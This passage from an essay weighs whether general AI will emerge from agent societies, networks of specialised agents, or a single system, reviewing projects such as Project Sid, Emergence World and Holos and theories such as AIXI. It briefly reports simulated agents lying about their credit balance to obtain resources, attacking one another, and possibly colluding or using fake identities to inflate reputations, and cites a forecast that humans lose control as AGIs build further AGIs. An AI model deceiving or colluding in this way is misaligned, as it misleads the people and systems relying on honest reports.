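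In 2007 Goertzel forecast results within three to seven years, but by the end of 2014 there were no talking parrots that had learned language from a crowd of users, let alone an AGI. The missed forecast is weaker evidence against the idea itself, because the plan depended on enormous numbers of parrots and teachers, and a demonstration of one pet hardly tested it. It does suggest that getting started was harder than he expected. Users will only teach a parrot if it is good company from the beginning, and in 2008 nobody knew how to write a program for such a parrot.

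### Hutter's virtual society

Marcus Hutter, who had earlier devised the theoretical agent AIXI, imagined a virtual society to explore a different question. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) asks what would happen if computing power kept growing so fast that, on paper, it became infinite at a finite date. Hutter's default scenario was a society of interacting intelligent agents in a virtual world. Its first members might be human-built AIs or human minds running as software. In the Overcoming Bias post *Hutter on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Hutter's expectation that people would eventually lose control and that AGIs would then build further AGIs while competing for limited resources.

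Hutter therefore starts with members that are already general, so his scenario belongs with the sequel claim. It is still useful here because he asks what more computation would do for such a society.

If the computers become twice as fast and the whole virtual world speeds up with them, the agents think twice as fast, but so does everyone they deal with, so nothing changes from the inside. An outside observer would see a speed explosion, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If the operators instead use the extra computation to add agents, the society may gain specialists and ideas, as a village does when it grows into a city, but each agent has only as much computation as before, so its individual intelligence remains bounded. For individuals to keep becoming more intelligent, each would need more computation, and Hanson notes that Hutter wasn't sure how far beyond a human even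 that could take them, as opposed to merely making them think faster.

Hutter's point implies that adding more agents can't raise every member's ability without limit, but it doesn't rule out the training claim. An agent with plenty of computation may use it badly at first and learn from its neighbours to use it better.

Hutter also thought the kind of society mattered. If its members are free to compete for computation, evolutionary pressure should favour more intelligent agents and might eventually produce a society of maximally intelligent individuals. He did not expect this in a world with a single inhabitant or in a tightly controlled society. A company that runs a thousand obedient copies of one model would therefore probably not see this kind of evolution, even with very large computers.

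### Generative Agents

Large language models removed Goertzel's main obstacle, because a character could now hold a conversation from the start. *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford project, used such a model to populate Smallville, a small sandbox town, with 25 characters.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a later project of the same general kind, summarises the Smallville architecture as a memory stream, importance scores and a loop of reflection. The program keeps a running list of what each resident sees and does, and rates each entry's importance. Before a resident acts, the program gives the language model the entries that seem relevant. From time to time, the model draws more general conclusions from recent memories and adds them to the list, so later reflections can build on earlier ones.

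This let the residents keep up relationships and plans over several simulated days. In the best-known episode, residents spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party and some of them turned up at the right time. The researchers had given one resident the wish to hold the party, but the spread of the news and the coordination emerged. The idea of a party and the knowledge of how people behave at one came from the researchers and the model's training text.

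The project aimed for believable behaviour, which didn't require the residents to become more capable. Their memories grew, but the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same. *TerraLingua* (2026), a later simulation, also objects that Smallville was largely static, with fixed roles and a fixed range of interactions, which limited how far the town could develop.

### Project Sid

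In 2024 the company Altera moved the experiment to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings. *Project Sid* (2024) describes runs with between 10 and more than 1,000 agents. In the largest runs the game server could not keep up and agents occasionally stopped responding, so the largest simulation Altera analysed had 500 agents.

Altera designed its architecture, PIANO, to deal with agents that say one thing and do another, a problem Goertzel never got far enough to face. An agent with separate modules for talking and acting may promise a neighbour a pickaxe and then wander off to explore. The neighbour now believes it has a pickaxe, and the error spreads. PIANO runs about ten modules at once, including memory, goal generation and social awareness, but one central controller makes all important decisions. The controller receives a reduced summary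 of the situation and passes its decision to the other modules, so that what the agent says is more likely to match what it does.

In one experiment, 30 agents with the same personality and the same goal, to build an efficient village, settled into different jobs within 20 minutes. Some farmed and others mined or stood guard, and their actions fitted their roles. When Altera removed the social module, the roles no longer lasted. This is good evidence that the division of labour came from the agents' awareness of one another. The agents started with some help, because their memories already contained the locations of a farm, a mine, a pasture, a forest and a town hall.

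In another experiment, Altera wrote a tax law that required agents to put about 20% of their belongings in a community chest, and a procedure for amending it. Three influencers campaigned either for or against taxation among 25 taxpayers, and a special agent ran the elections. After an anti-tax campaign, the agents voted for a lower rate, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. When Altera froze the law, payments stayed the same despite the campaigning. The agents followed and changed the law, but they didn't invent taxation or voting.

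In the 500-agent simulation, topics of conversation rose and fell differently across towns, with pranks popular in one and environmental themes in another. Altera also designated 20 agents as priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a flying spaghetti monster, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. Altera counted an agent as a direct convert if it used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it mentioned pasta or spaghetti. These counts measure the spread of words rather than belief, since an agent that complained about the Pastafarian priests would also have counted as a convert.

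Altera measured ability by counting how many different items agents obtained, a sensible test in Minecraft because advanced items require a long chain of earlier ones. Agents averaged 17 items after half an hour, and the best reached 30 to 40, about as many as a human player with some experience. But Altera had placed these agents too far apart to interact, so the benchmark did not measure the effect of society. In a longer run under the same conditions, 49 agents together collected about 320 different items, a third of those in the game, and then stopped finding new ones well within four hours.

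The results also depended on the language model, since models older than GPT-4o couldn't match them. Altera acknowledged that, because the model learned from human writing, the simulation can't show how democracy or money would emerge among agents that had never heard of them. The agents also lacked robust drives such as survival or curiosity.

### Larger and harsher worlds

More recent projects have dealt with two of the obvious complaints about these worlds, that they ended too soon and that agents had little to lose in them.

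*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public world with tens of thousands of agents that get hungry and tired and have to earn a living. Goods require specific materials that have no substitutes, prices move with every trade, and better jobs require education. Each agent's planner divides a long-term goal into branches such as trading, production and social life, then into smaller tasks. Before the agent acts, a simulator checks the planned steps against the rules of the world and repairs those that would fail. A short-term memory tracks what the agent is doing, and lasting lessons go into a profile that changes over time. People can also steer their agents by giving them goals or short commands.

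The traders' behaviour wasn't scripted, and the world produced markets that resemble real ones in some statistical respects, such as long calm periods and occasional extreme price changes. Wealth also rose with education (a correlation of about 0.65), but this is unsurprising because Fan and colleagues had written a rule that reserves certain jobs for educated agents. They also tested the architecture with 80 agents in each version. Dividing goals into branches and objectives clearly helped agents pursuing several aims at once, and raised their education scores by 14.5 points. That is a real improvement in ability, but it came from the planner that the developers wrote, much as the improvement in Project Sid came from better modules and a better model.

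TerraLingua adds finite lifespans and reproduction, which requires limited resources. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a review of such systems, notes that agents leave behind traces and artefacts that later agents use. This makes TerraLingua the closest of these worlds to cumulative culture. It is the right kind of environment for Leibo and colleagues' argument, though later agents can use an artefact without becoming more capable.

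Emergence World is smaller but documented in unusual detail. Akkil and colleagues ran five parallel worlds for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the worlds used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used all four. Agents had more than 120 tools, some of which they could use only in certain places, such as the library or the town hall. They also had a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. Agents died if they ran out of energy.

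The worlds diverged within a week. All ten Claude agents survived, and they passed almost everything they voted on. The Grok agents attacked one another and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, and they died as well. All the Gemini agents survived despite constant theft and arson. In the mixed world, three agents survived. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run of each world and warn against ranking the models, all of which were cheaper versions. The starting conditions were identical, though, so the model that a society's members shared evidently shaped much of its character.

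Grok agents also behaved better in the mixed world, where they broke the rules in only 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% when they lived among themselves. Living in a society can therefore improve agents' behaviour without any change in their weights, but this doesn't show that it makes them more capable.

The most telling result for the collective route is how little the agents invented. They could write new tools and, if the others approved, make them available to everyone. Across all five worlds they added 59 articles to their constitutions but only two tools, which they used nine times altogether. Neither tool did much that the existing ones couldn't do. The mixed world was more encouraging. A Claude agent there analysed 2,110 recorded actions, cited four earlier papers written in that world, one of them by the other Claude agent, and registered four predictions for later checking.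 If later agents had corrected and extended this work, it would have been a small research tradition. However, Akkil and colleagues did not check the agent's conclusions, and both Claude agents already knew from their training what a scientific paper looks like.

### What a real test of the plan would need

None of these projects has shown that living in a virtual society made an agent more generally capable, and most weren't designed to test this. A test would need a persistent world, agents whose weights can change, resources worth competing for, and a measure of ability that comes from outside the world.

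Persistence is the easiest to arrange. Project Sid's longest runs took four hours, whereas AIvilization operates continuously. But a world can keep running after its agents stop encountering anything new. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes repeated runs with 50 agents each, in which a broad network of contacts shrank into lasting pairs. An agent that talks mainly to one familiar partner faces few of the social challenges it is supposed to learn from, so designers might have to give agents reasons to deal with strangers.

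Getting agents to learn by changing their weights is harder. In most of these worlds, an agent learns by adding to its notes. This can achieve a lot, and *Conversable Complexity* describes a system whose group behaviour adapts without any change to the weights. Learning through notes might be enough for the composition claim, because the shared notes would be part of the network. But the training claim is about what an individual agent becomes, and if an agent loses its new ability when someone deletes its notes, the society has improved the notes more than the agent. Updating the weights from the agents' own output risks the deterioration that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues described, so something has to select the experience worth learning from.

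Game-playing agents show that such training is possible in virtual worlds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) discusses SIMA, an agent trained across many 3D games. SIMA follows instructions in ordinary language, using the screen as input and acting through a keyboard and mouse. Its results support claims about transfer and exploration within the worlds where researchers tested it, but it is not a member of a society of agents.

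Scarce resources could select among agents, as they do in Hutter's scenario, since agents that use their resources well would survive to be copied. But this may not select for general intelligence. In Emergence World, agents begged for credits by claiming they had none left when the ledger showed that they did. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude world alone, which was otherwise free of crime. If the next generation had been trained on the survivors' habits, it might have been better at begging. Scarcity therefore has to come with problems that an agent can't solve by cheating its neighbours, such as working out why a harvest is failing.

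Testing agents outside their virtual world would help distinguish a clever society from one that has merely adapted to its own rules. Wealth in AIvilization is not a suitable measure, because an agent can get rich by mastering a market that exists nowhere else. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* offers a good method. At eleven checkpoints, the experimenters saved each agent's complete state and tested a copy outside the world, so the test didn't disturb the society. With a broad set of unfamiliar tasks, the same procedure could track whether agents become more general over time. It would also need a control, an identical agent that spends as long in the same world with the same computation and freedom to learn, but without other agents.

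## The view that AGI will be a network of systems, not one

The composition claim requires less of individual agents than the plans for virtual worlds did, because no agent has to become general as long as the network can do whatever a person can. Researchers have based their arguments for it on history, the economics of specialised software and studies of diverse teams, and one group has tried to prove mathematically that specialists outperform a single learner.

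### Earlier jumps in intelligence

Evans and colleagues argue that each of several earlier jumps in intelligence came from a new social unit, not from better individual brains. Primates grew more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language made cumulative culture possible. Writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods than any individual could manage. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts. He didn't understand what the accounts did for the wider economy, so they consider the accounting system functionally more intelligent than he was.

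They see AI as the next step because language models learn from the written record of all this social activity. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, as people and AI agents combine in changing groups. One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem might also copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same.

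The primate example is doubtful because DeCasien, Williams and Higham found that diet predicts brain size better than group size does. Language and writing are better examples, but the people involved already had general intelligence by the usual standard. The scribe, for instance, could presumably also cook, bargain and bring up children. His case is better evidence of what a group of AGIs might achieve than of how the first AGI will arise. Evans and colleagues also appeal to the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to animals, in which the parts really were much simpler than the whole. A brain can have general intelligence even though none of its nerve cells does, but it is so tightly integrated that most people would call it one system.

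They claim that if AI follows the path of earlier transitions, a network is far more likely than a single mind. They don't try to show that a single system is impossible.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues start from the observation that present models are uneven and may answer doctoral-level questions, then fail at something trivial. They use a request for a financial analysis to illustrate how agents with different weaknesses can make up for one another's failures.

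1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides it up.
2. Agent B, which can search the web, finds market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, takes the figures and the market news and analyses the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

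Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the four agents can do financial analysis together, although none can do it alone. But B, C and D differ mainly in their tools. Agent A could probably write the report by itself if it had a search engine, a document parser and permission to run code, and many commercial agents already have all three.

Two other reasons for specialisation are harder to overcome. One is the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and calls. A developer who builds a harness for tax law puts a lot of knowledge of the field into it and makes the agent follow the field's routines, which can make the agent worse at everything else. Agents running on the same model can therefore have different skills. The other reason is cost. Tomašev and colleagues expect that even if frontier models become much cheaper, a specialised model will often be slightly cheaper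 still.

Tomašev and colleagues attach great importance to shared protocols because specialist agents are no use to each other if they can't communicate. Examples include the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents find one another and delegate work. These protocols reduce transaction costs, meaning the trouble and expense of finding, connecting to and using another agent. If those costs stay high, the network remains sparse and general ability arrives late or not at all. If they fall almost to zero, businesses may connect so many agents so quickly that general ability arrives suddenly. The timing would depend on firms as much as on laboratories, and firms can be slow to adapt. When they adopted electricity and information technology, measured productivity at first suffered while they reorganised.

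A better orchestrator could also bring a sudden change, because it would make better use of agents that already exist. Or there might be no orchestrator, with agents buying skills from one another and perhaps from people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that included people a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work.

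If routing used no resources and never went wrong, the network could do everything its best member could, so it would reach any threshold of general ability no later than that member. This makes the hypothesis look almost certain to be true, but it matters only if the network gets there noticeably earlier than the best single agent, and hardly anyone would care about a lead of two weeks.

How long the gap lasts depends on how uneven the best single agents remain, because a network has less to add as they overcome their weaknesses. On some measures they are improving quickly. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the research organisation METR put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, for tasks it completes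 about half the time.

Tomašev and colleagues call their scenario highly plausible, but they don't claim that a network is necessary, or even that it is the most likely outcome.

### The argument from diversity

In the patchwork hypothesis, agents help each other because they can do different tasks. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) focus more on agents that approach the same task differently. They base their argument mainly on how science works.

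They think diverse groups try more hypotheses, are slower to settle on a wrong one, and can let some members be cautious while others take risks. Their best example is the peptic ulcer. Researchers long disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers, until an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria and research on a bacterial cause almost stopped. A few dissenters carried on, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the decisive evidence for a bacterial infection. If everyone had reasoned alike, the correct hypothesis might have died out.

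Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI agents to gain at least as much from diversity as scientists do. Diversity causes misunderstandings and personal friction in human groups, whereas among AI agents it would mostly require extra computation. They also cite a theorem to show that the advantage doesn't depend on anything peculiar to humans.

### The Hong-Page theorem and its critics

Lu Hong and Scott Page published the theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver is a rule that takes any starting solution and returns one that is at least as good. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

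*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers, here called P, Q and R.

| Starting solution | Value | P returns | Q returns | R returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

P is the best individual, reaching an average value of 3/4 over the four starting points, while Q and R each average 11/16. But a hundred copies of P that start from a will all stop at b. P and Q together reach d, the best solution, from every starting point. From a, for example, P moves to b, Q moves from b to c, and P moves from c to d.

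The theorem extends this to teams drawn at random from a large population. As the pool of candidates grows, it contains more copies of the best solver, so a team of top performers eventually consists of copies of one individual. A random team of the same size, if large enough, contains different solvers and outperforms the team of top performers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, an early critic, called the arguments "fundamentally flawed" in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. As Romaniega explains, she found that the theorem was false as published, because it fails if two solutions can have the same value. Adding a condition repairs it, but Romaniega thinks the repaired theorem has little content. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that for every solution except the best one there is a solver who can improve it, and that even the best solver sometimes gets stuck. It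 follows almost immediately that all the solvers together always find the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't. Most of the remaining mathematics ensures that one team consists of copies of the best solver and the other of a mixture of solvers.

Romaniega also objects to the assumption that copies add nothing. A hundred copies of a great mathematician could divide the work, or one could take over when another tired. He proves that ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic.

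He overstates his case at one point, when he says that a group without P cannot outperform P in the example above. Q and R together get from a or b to c, so their average is 13/16, better than P's 3/4. Two mediocre solvers can therefore beat the best one when they get stuck in different places. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's models, reasonably concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't give reliable evidence of when it does.

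For AI, the theorem's most important assumption is that every solver sometimes gets stuck. This excludes a single program that tries P's and Q's methods in turn, which would always reach d. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether one system could contain enough different methods to be general. The theorem does give some reason to prefer a team of different models to many copies of one.

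Singer and Garzino Demo accept that it matters how the agents differ. They think telling a model to criticise its own answer isn't enough, because the critic has the same gaps in its training. Yet two of the three kinds of diversity they recommend have the same weakness. One comes from randomness in how a model chooses its words, and the second from prompts, as when one copy of a model reasons as an economist and another as a political theorist. Only the third kind, which comes from different training data or architectures, clearly gives the agents different blind spots.

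Most of their argument supports the claim that a diverse group would be better at discovery. They draw a stronger conclusion, that transformative AI is within reach "but only if we see it as fundamentally many, not one". Comparing scientific communities with lone scientists can't establish this, since a single AI need not have a lone scientist's limitations.

### A proof that specialists win

In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove what the other authors argue informally. They compare one learner that has to master every kind of task with a set of specialists and a router that sends each input to the right specialist.

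They assume that the world's tasks fall into K kinds. Describing an input, such as an image or a document, takes a very large number of measurements, D. But the inputs for any one kind of task vary in only a few ways, at most d, just as one number gives a car's position along a road even though the road runs through three-dimensional space. Each kind also has its own rule for getting from inputs to answers and its own best setting of a model's parameters. In the simplest version, different kinds of task share no relevant features and the router makes almost no mistakes.

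Liao and colleagues call their first result the Average Trap. Imagine a model with one dial, where one task needs the dial at 0 and another needs it at 10. If both tasks matter equally and are equally sensitive to error, the best compromise is 5, and the model does neither task well. In general, a single model's penalty grows with the square of the distance between its setting and the best setting for each task, and the penalty is larger where performance falls off steeply.

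The second result concerns data. With N training examples, the single learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/D), and the specialists' error in proportion to K × N^(−1/d). To reach a small error ε, the single learner needs about (1/ε)^D examples and the specialists about (K/ε)^d. With K = 5 kinds of task, D = 10, d = 2 and a target error of 0.1, the single learner needs ten billion examples and the specialists need 2,500, ignoring constants.

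The comparison is unfair to the single learner, which weakens what would otherwise be a very strong argument for specialists. The specialists are given a router and the few features that matter for each task, whereas Liao and colleagues treat the single learner's inputs as if they could lie anywhere in the D-dimensional space, which contradicts their own description of the world. A very simple single learner could answer each new question by looking up the most similar example it has seen. If all the examples lie on a few low-dimensional surfaces, the nearest one gets closer as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on d, not D, so this learner would get most of the specialists' advantage.

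The Average Trap has a similar problem. A real model has billions of parameters and its output depends on the input, so the same parameters can produce a poem for one request and a tax return for another. The penalty applies only if no single setting of the parameters suits all the tasks. But Liao and colleagues derive the error rates by assuming a model large enough to fit all its training examples, and such a model needn't compromise between tasks.

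They also consider what happens when the assumptions fail and the router makes mistakes. These mistakes become more frequent as the number of specialists, K, grows, so they expect the best number to be somewhere between one and very many. Their formula doesn't produce such a number, because the part they say decreases with K actually increases, and so does the part for routing errors. Under the formula, a single learner is therefore the best choice unless d falls as K rises.

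They also allow tasks to overlap and find that the advantage shrinks but disappears only when the overlap is complete. That holds only when the target error is extremely small. In the example with five kinds of task, by their formula, the single learner does better once the overlap exceeds about 83%. Nobody knows how much real tasks overlap, but reading a contract and reading a medical paper clearly have a lot in common.

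### When one model contains its own router

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network is a router. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it activates only a few sub-networks, called experts. Singer and Garzino Demo note that most leading language models now have this design. Developers train the whole network together and release it as one model.

Liao and colleagues say that such models fit the routing part of their theory, and they count the models' success as support for it. But in that case, a single model with internal experts gets the same benefit from specialisation as a network of agents, so the proof gives no reason to prefer the network, even if all its assumptions are true.

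Liao and colleagues reply that agents can do more than experts. Agents have their own parameters, reason over many steps, use tools and pass work along complicated chains. A single agent can also use tools and take many steps, so the chains are the most distinctive part of the reply. They extend their theory to cover these chains. Each agent's error counts in proportion to its influence on the final answer, and a mistake early in a long chain can grow unless a later agent, such as a critic, catches it. They conclude that a well-designed chain keeps the advantage over a single learner, but this conclusion relies on the same error rates as before.

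Singer and Garzino Demo give a different reason for not counting a mixture-of-experts model as many systems. Its experts learn together towards one objective and share much of the network, so they tend to have the same blind spots. This objection still holds, because routing doesn't make the experts' mistakes independent. But answering it may not require a large network, since two or three models from different developers that check one another's work might be enough.

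Liao and colleagues call a system of agents "necessary" and the "inevitable" successor to scaling up single models, although their subtitle calls it only a foreseeable pathway. At most, their mathematics shows that a network would need less data or fewer parameters than a single system. In their formula, the single learner's error also falls towards zero as the data grow, so a single system would eventually succeed too.

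### Holos

Some of the same researchers have started to build such a network. In *Holos*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform meant to host millions of specialised agents over long periods. They call collective intelligence a more plausible path to AGI than a single model, but they do not claim that a network is necessary. One of their reasons is the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm outperforms any other on average across all possible tasks. But a network with a router is also a learning algorithm, so the theorem limits it equally.

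When a user makes a request, an orchestrator divides it into subtasks without deciding which agents will do them. A dispatcher then searches for suitable agents and invites others to bid. A ranking model chooses among them by relevance, past performance, price and the user's requirements. Another program scores each result from 0 to 10, and the orchestrator decides whether to continue, try again or change the plan. Agents earn credit for good work, which helps them win later jobs.

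Nie and colleagues report that a modest server with 8 GB of memory hosted 1,052,065 agents, nearly all of them dormant. A dormant agent is a stored profile of about 739 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. The platform adds a language model and tools only when the agent has work to do. Finding a particular specialist took about 70 seconds among 100,000 agents and more than 180 seconds among a million.

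They also simulated the market with mock tasks and agents of preset ability. After about 200 rounds of 100 tasks, the agents' earnings matched their ability almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. In another simulation, excellent agents won 87.5% of the work. The market can evidently identify good agents when scores are honest, but Nie and colleagues acknowledge that agents could inflate their reputations by colluding or creating fake identities.

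The most informative experiment used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Nie and colleagues deliberately made some of the chosen agents fail, to test whether the platform would recover. The platform answered between 34.6% and 38.6% of the questions correctly however often the agents failed. Even when every agent it first chose failed, it got 36.6% right, though it needed about six attempts per task instead of one.

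Nie and colleagues rightly present this as resilience. But if the agents had complementary skills, losing the best match for every question should have lowered the score. It hardly changed, so the replacements (or the orchestrator, which does the work itself when every other agent fails) were apparently about as good as the specialists. The experiment also didn't test a single model working alone, so it can't show that the network solved anything its members couldn't.

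## The view that a single system is enough

Defenders of the single-system route need to show only that one agent can become general, regardless of what a population could achieve. Their theoretical argument starts from a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on how an agent developed. Their practical argument is based on language models, which learn from human writing without developing among other AIs.

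### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a definition that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a chatbot. They took intelligence to be the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
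- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
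- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

The goal is part of the environment, since the environment issues the rewards. Because total reward is capped, Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how to compare an agent that quickly earns 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds and then earns 1.

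There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the right answer to what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a formula with fourth powers fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

As a toy example, suppose there were only three environments. In Repeat, the agent earns rewards by pressing the same key every time. In Alternate, it earns them by switching between two keys. In the third, it plays chess against a fixed program. Suppose also that the shortest descriptions of these environments were 2, 3 and 6 bits long, though real ones would be much longer, especially for chess. We can then compare a program that only plays chess with a simple learner that is very bad at chess.

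| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | V of chess program | Weighted | V of simple learner | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Alternate | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| Score Υ | | | | 0.016 | | 0.325 |

The learner scores about twenty times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter similarly judge that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score low because it would fail in even the simplest environments outside chess. A router that sent each task to the better of the two programs would score 0.341. The pair would count as one agent because the formula places no limits on an agent's internal workings.

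### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score. At every step, AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every environment in E, starting with the weights 2^(−K(μ)).
2. It adjusts the weights according to how well each environment predicts what has happened so far.
3. It works out every possible future course of events and how likely each one is.
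4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI is a theoretical single agent that counts as generally intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition. If that definition is acceptable, nothing in the concept of general intelligence requires a society, which answers the conceptual argument that only communities are truly intelligent.

AIXI is much weaker evidence that a single system is enough in practice. Other agents might help a limited learner by giving it problems of the right difficulty or discoveries to copy. AIXI needs neither, because it starts with every computable hypothesis and has unlimited computation. An agent that could actually be built has to find good hypotheses, and AIXI does not show whether such an agent could do this alone.

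Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, working through all possible futures would take far too long. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score, too, is computable only asymptotically, meaning that one can approach its true value but never calculate it exactly. Legg and Hutter had already argued that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. This is a good defence of the measure, but it doesn't show how to build a system based on AIXI.

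The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the reference computer changes K by at most a constant, which they expect to be small, but ten extra bits make a weight about a thousand times smaller. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, Chess might have a shorter description than Repeat, and the chess program could get the higher score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether, though it welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments. These objections matter less to the choice between the two routes than they seem to. Different weights would change which abilities count most, and someone who thinks social life is central to intelligence could give more weight to environments full of other agents, but a corresponding version of AIXI would still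 score highest.

### When the environment contains equals

AIXI starts with a list of possible environments and shifts weight towards those that predict well, so it can learn to predict the true environment only if that environment is on the list. The list contains only computable environments. AIXI is not computable, so a world containing a second AIXI isn't on the list, and the usual guarantees no longer apply.

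Less powerful agents that learn in this way have similar trouble. In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other agents actually do. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best response of an agent that considers all of them.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the problem with an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each agent thinks the other has a plan of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other side defects, and then defect forever". The best response to that belief is a plan of the same form, so both agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's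 previous move, the best response is no longer among the plans they consider. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since such an agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

Their solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it to find out whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. This could lead to a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about which output it is itself more likely to produce, then produce the other one. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. If it answers this query by tossing a fair coin, the program produces each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong. Leike and colleagues prove that agents with access to such an oracle can consider every computable strategy, along with the best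 responses of other agents like themselves. No program can compute the oracle's answers, but one can produce a series of approximations that eventually settles on them, although no one can tell when it has.

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by changing its pattern, but if each starts out almost certain that any change will bring zero reward forever, neither will try one. Leike and colleagues show that agents can avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that explore this way approach an equilibrium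 in which none could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy alone.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) is an expanded version of the 2016 paper. It says that the earlier version neither stated nor proved a solution to the original problem fully correctly, and it provides such a solution.

The grain-of-truth problem shows that AIXI was an incomplete theory of intelligence, since a perfect agent should be able to cope with agents as capable as itself. The problem arises only in a world that already contains several extremely capable agents, so it does not show that an agent needs others like it to become intelligent. It is most relevant to the sequel claim.

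### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its own decisions as if they came from outside the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The group works mostly at Google and includes Hutter and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the paper with Evans and Bratton that predicts a plural intelligence explosion.

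Meulemans and colleagues' agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its choices become evidence about agents that resemble it. If it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, standard game theory recommends defecting, because that gives it a better result whatever the copy does. The agent instead reasons that the copy will make the same choice, so it cooperates, and both do better than if they had both defected. This reasoning, called evidential decision theory, is controversial. Critics object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so it shouldn't be treated as if it did.

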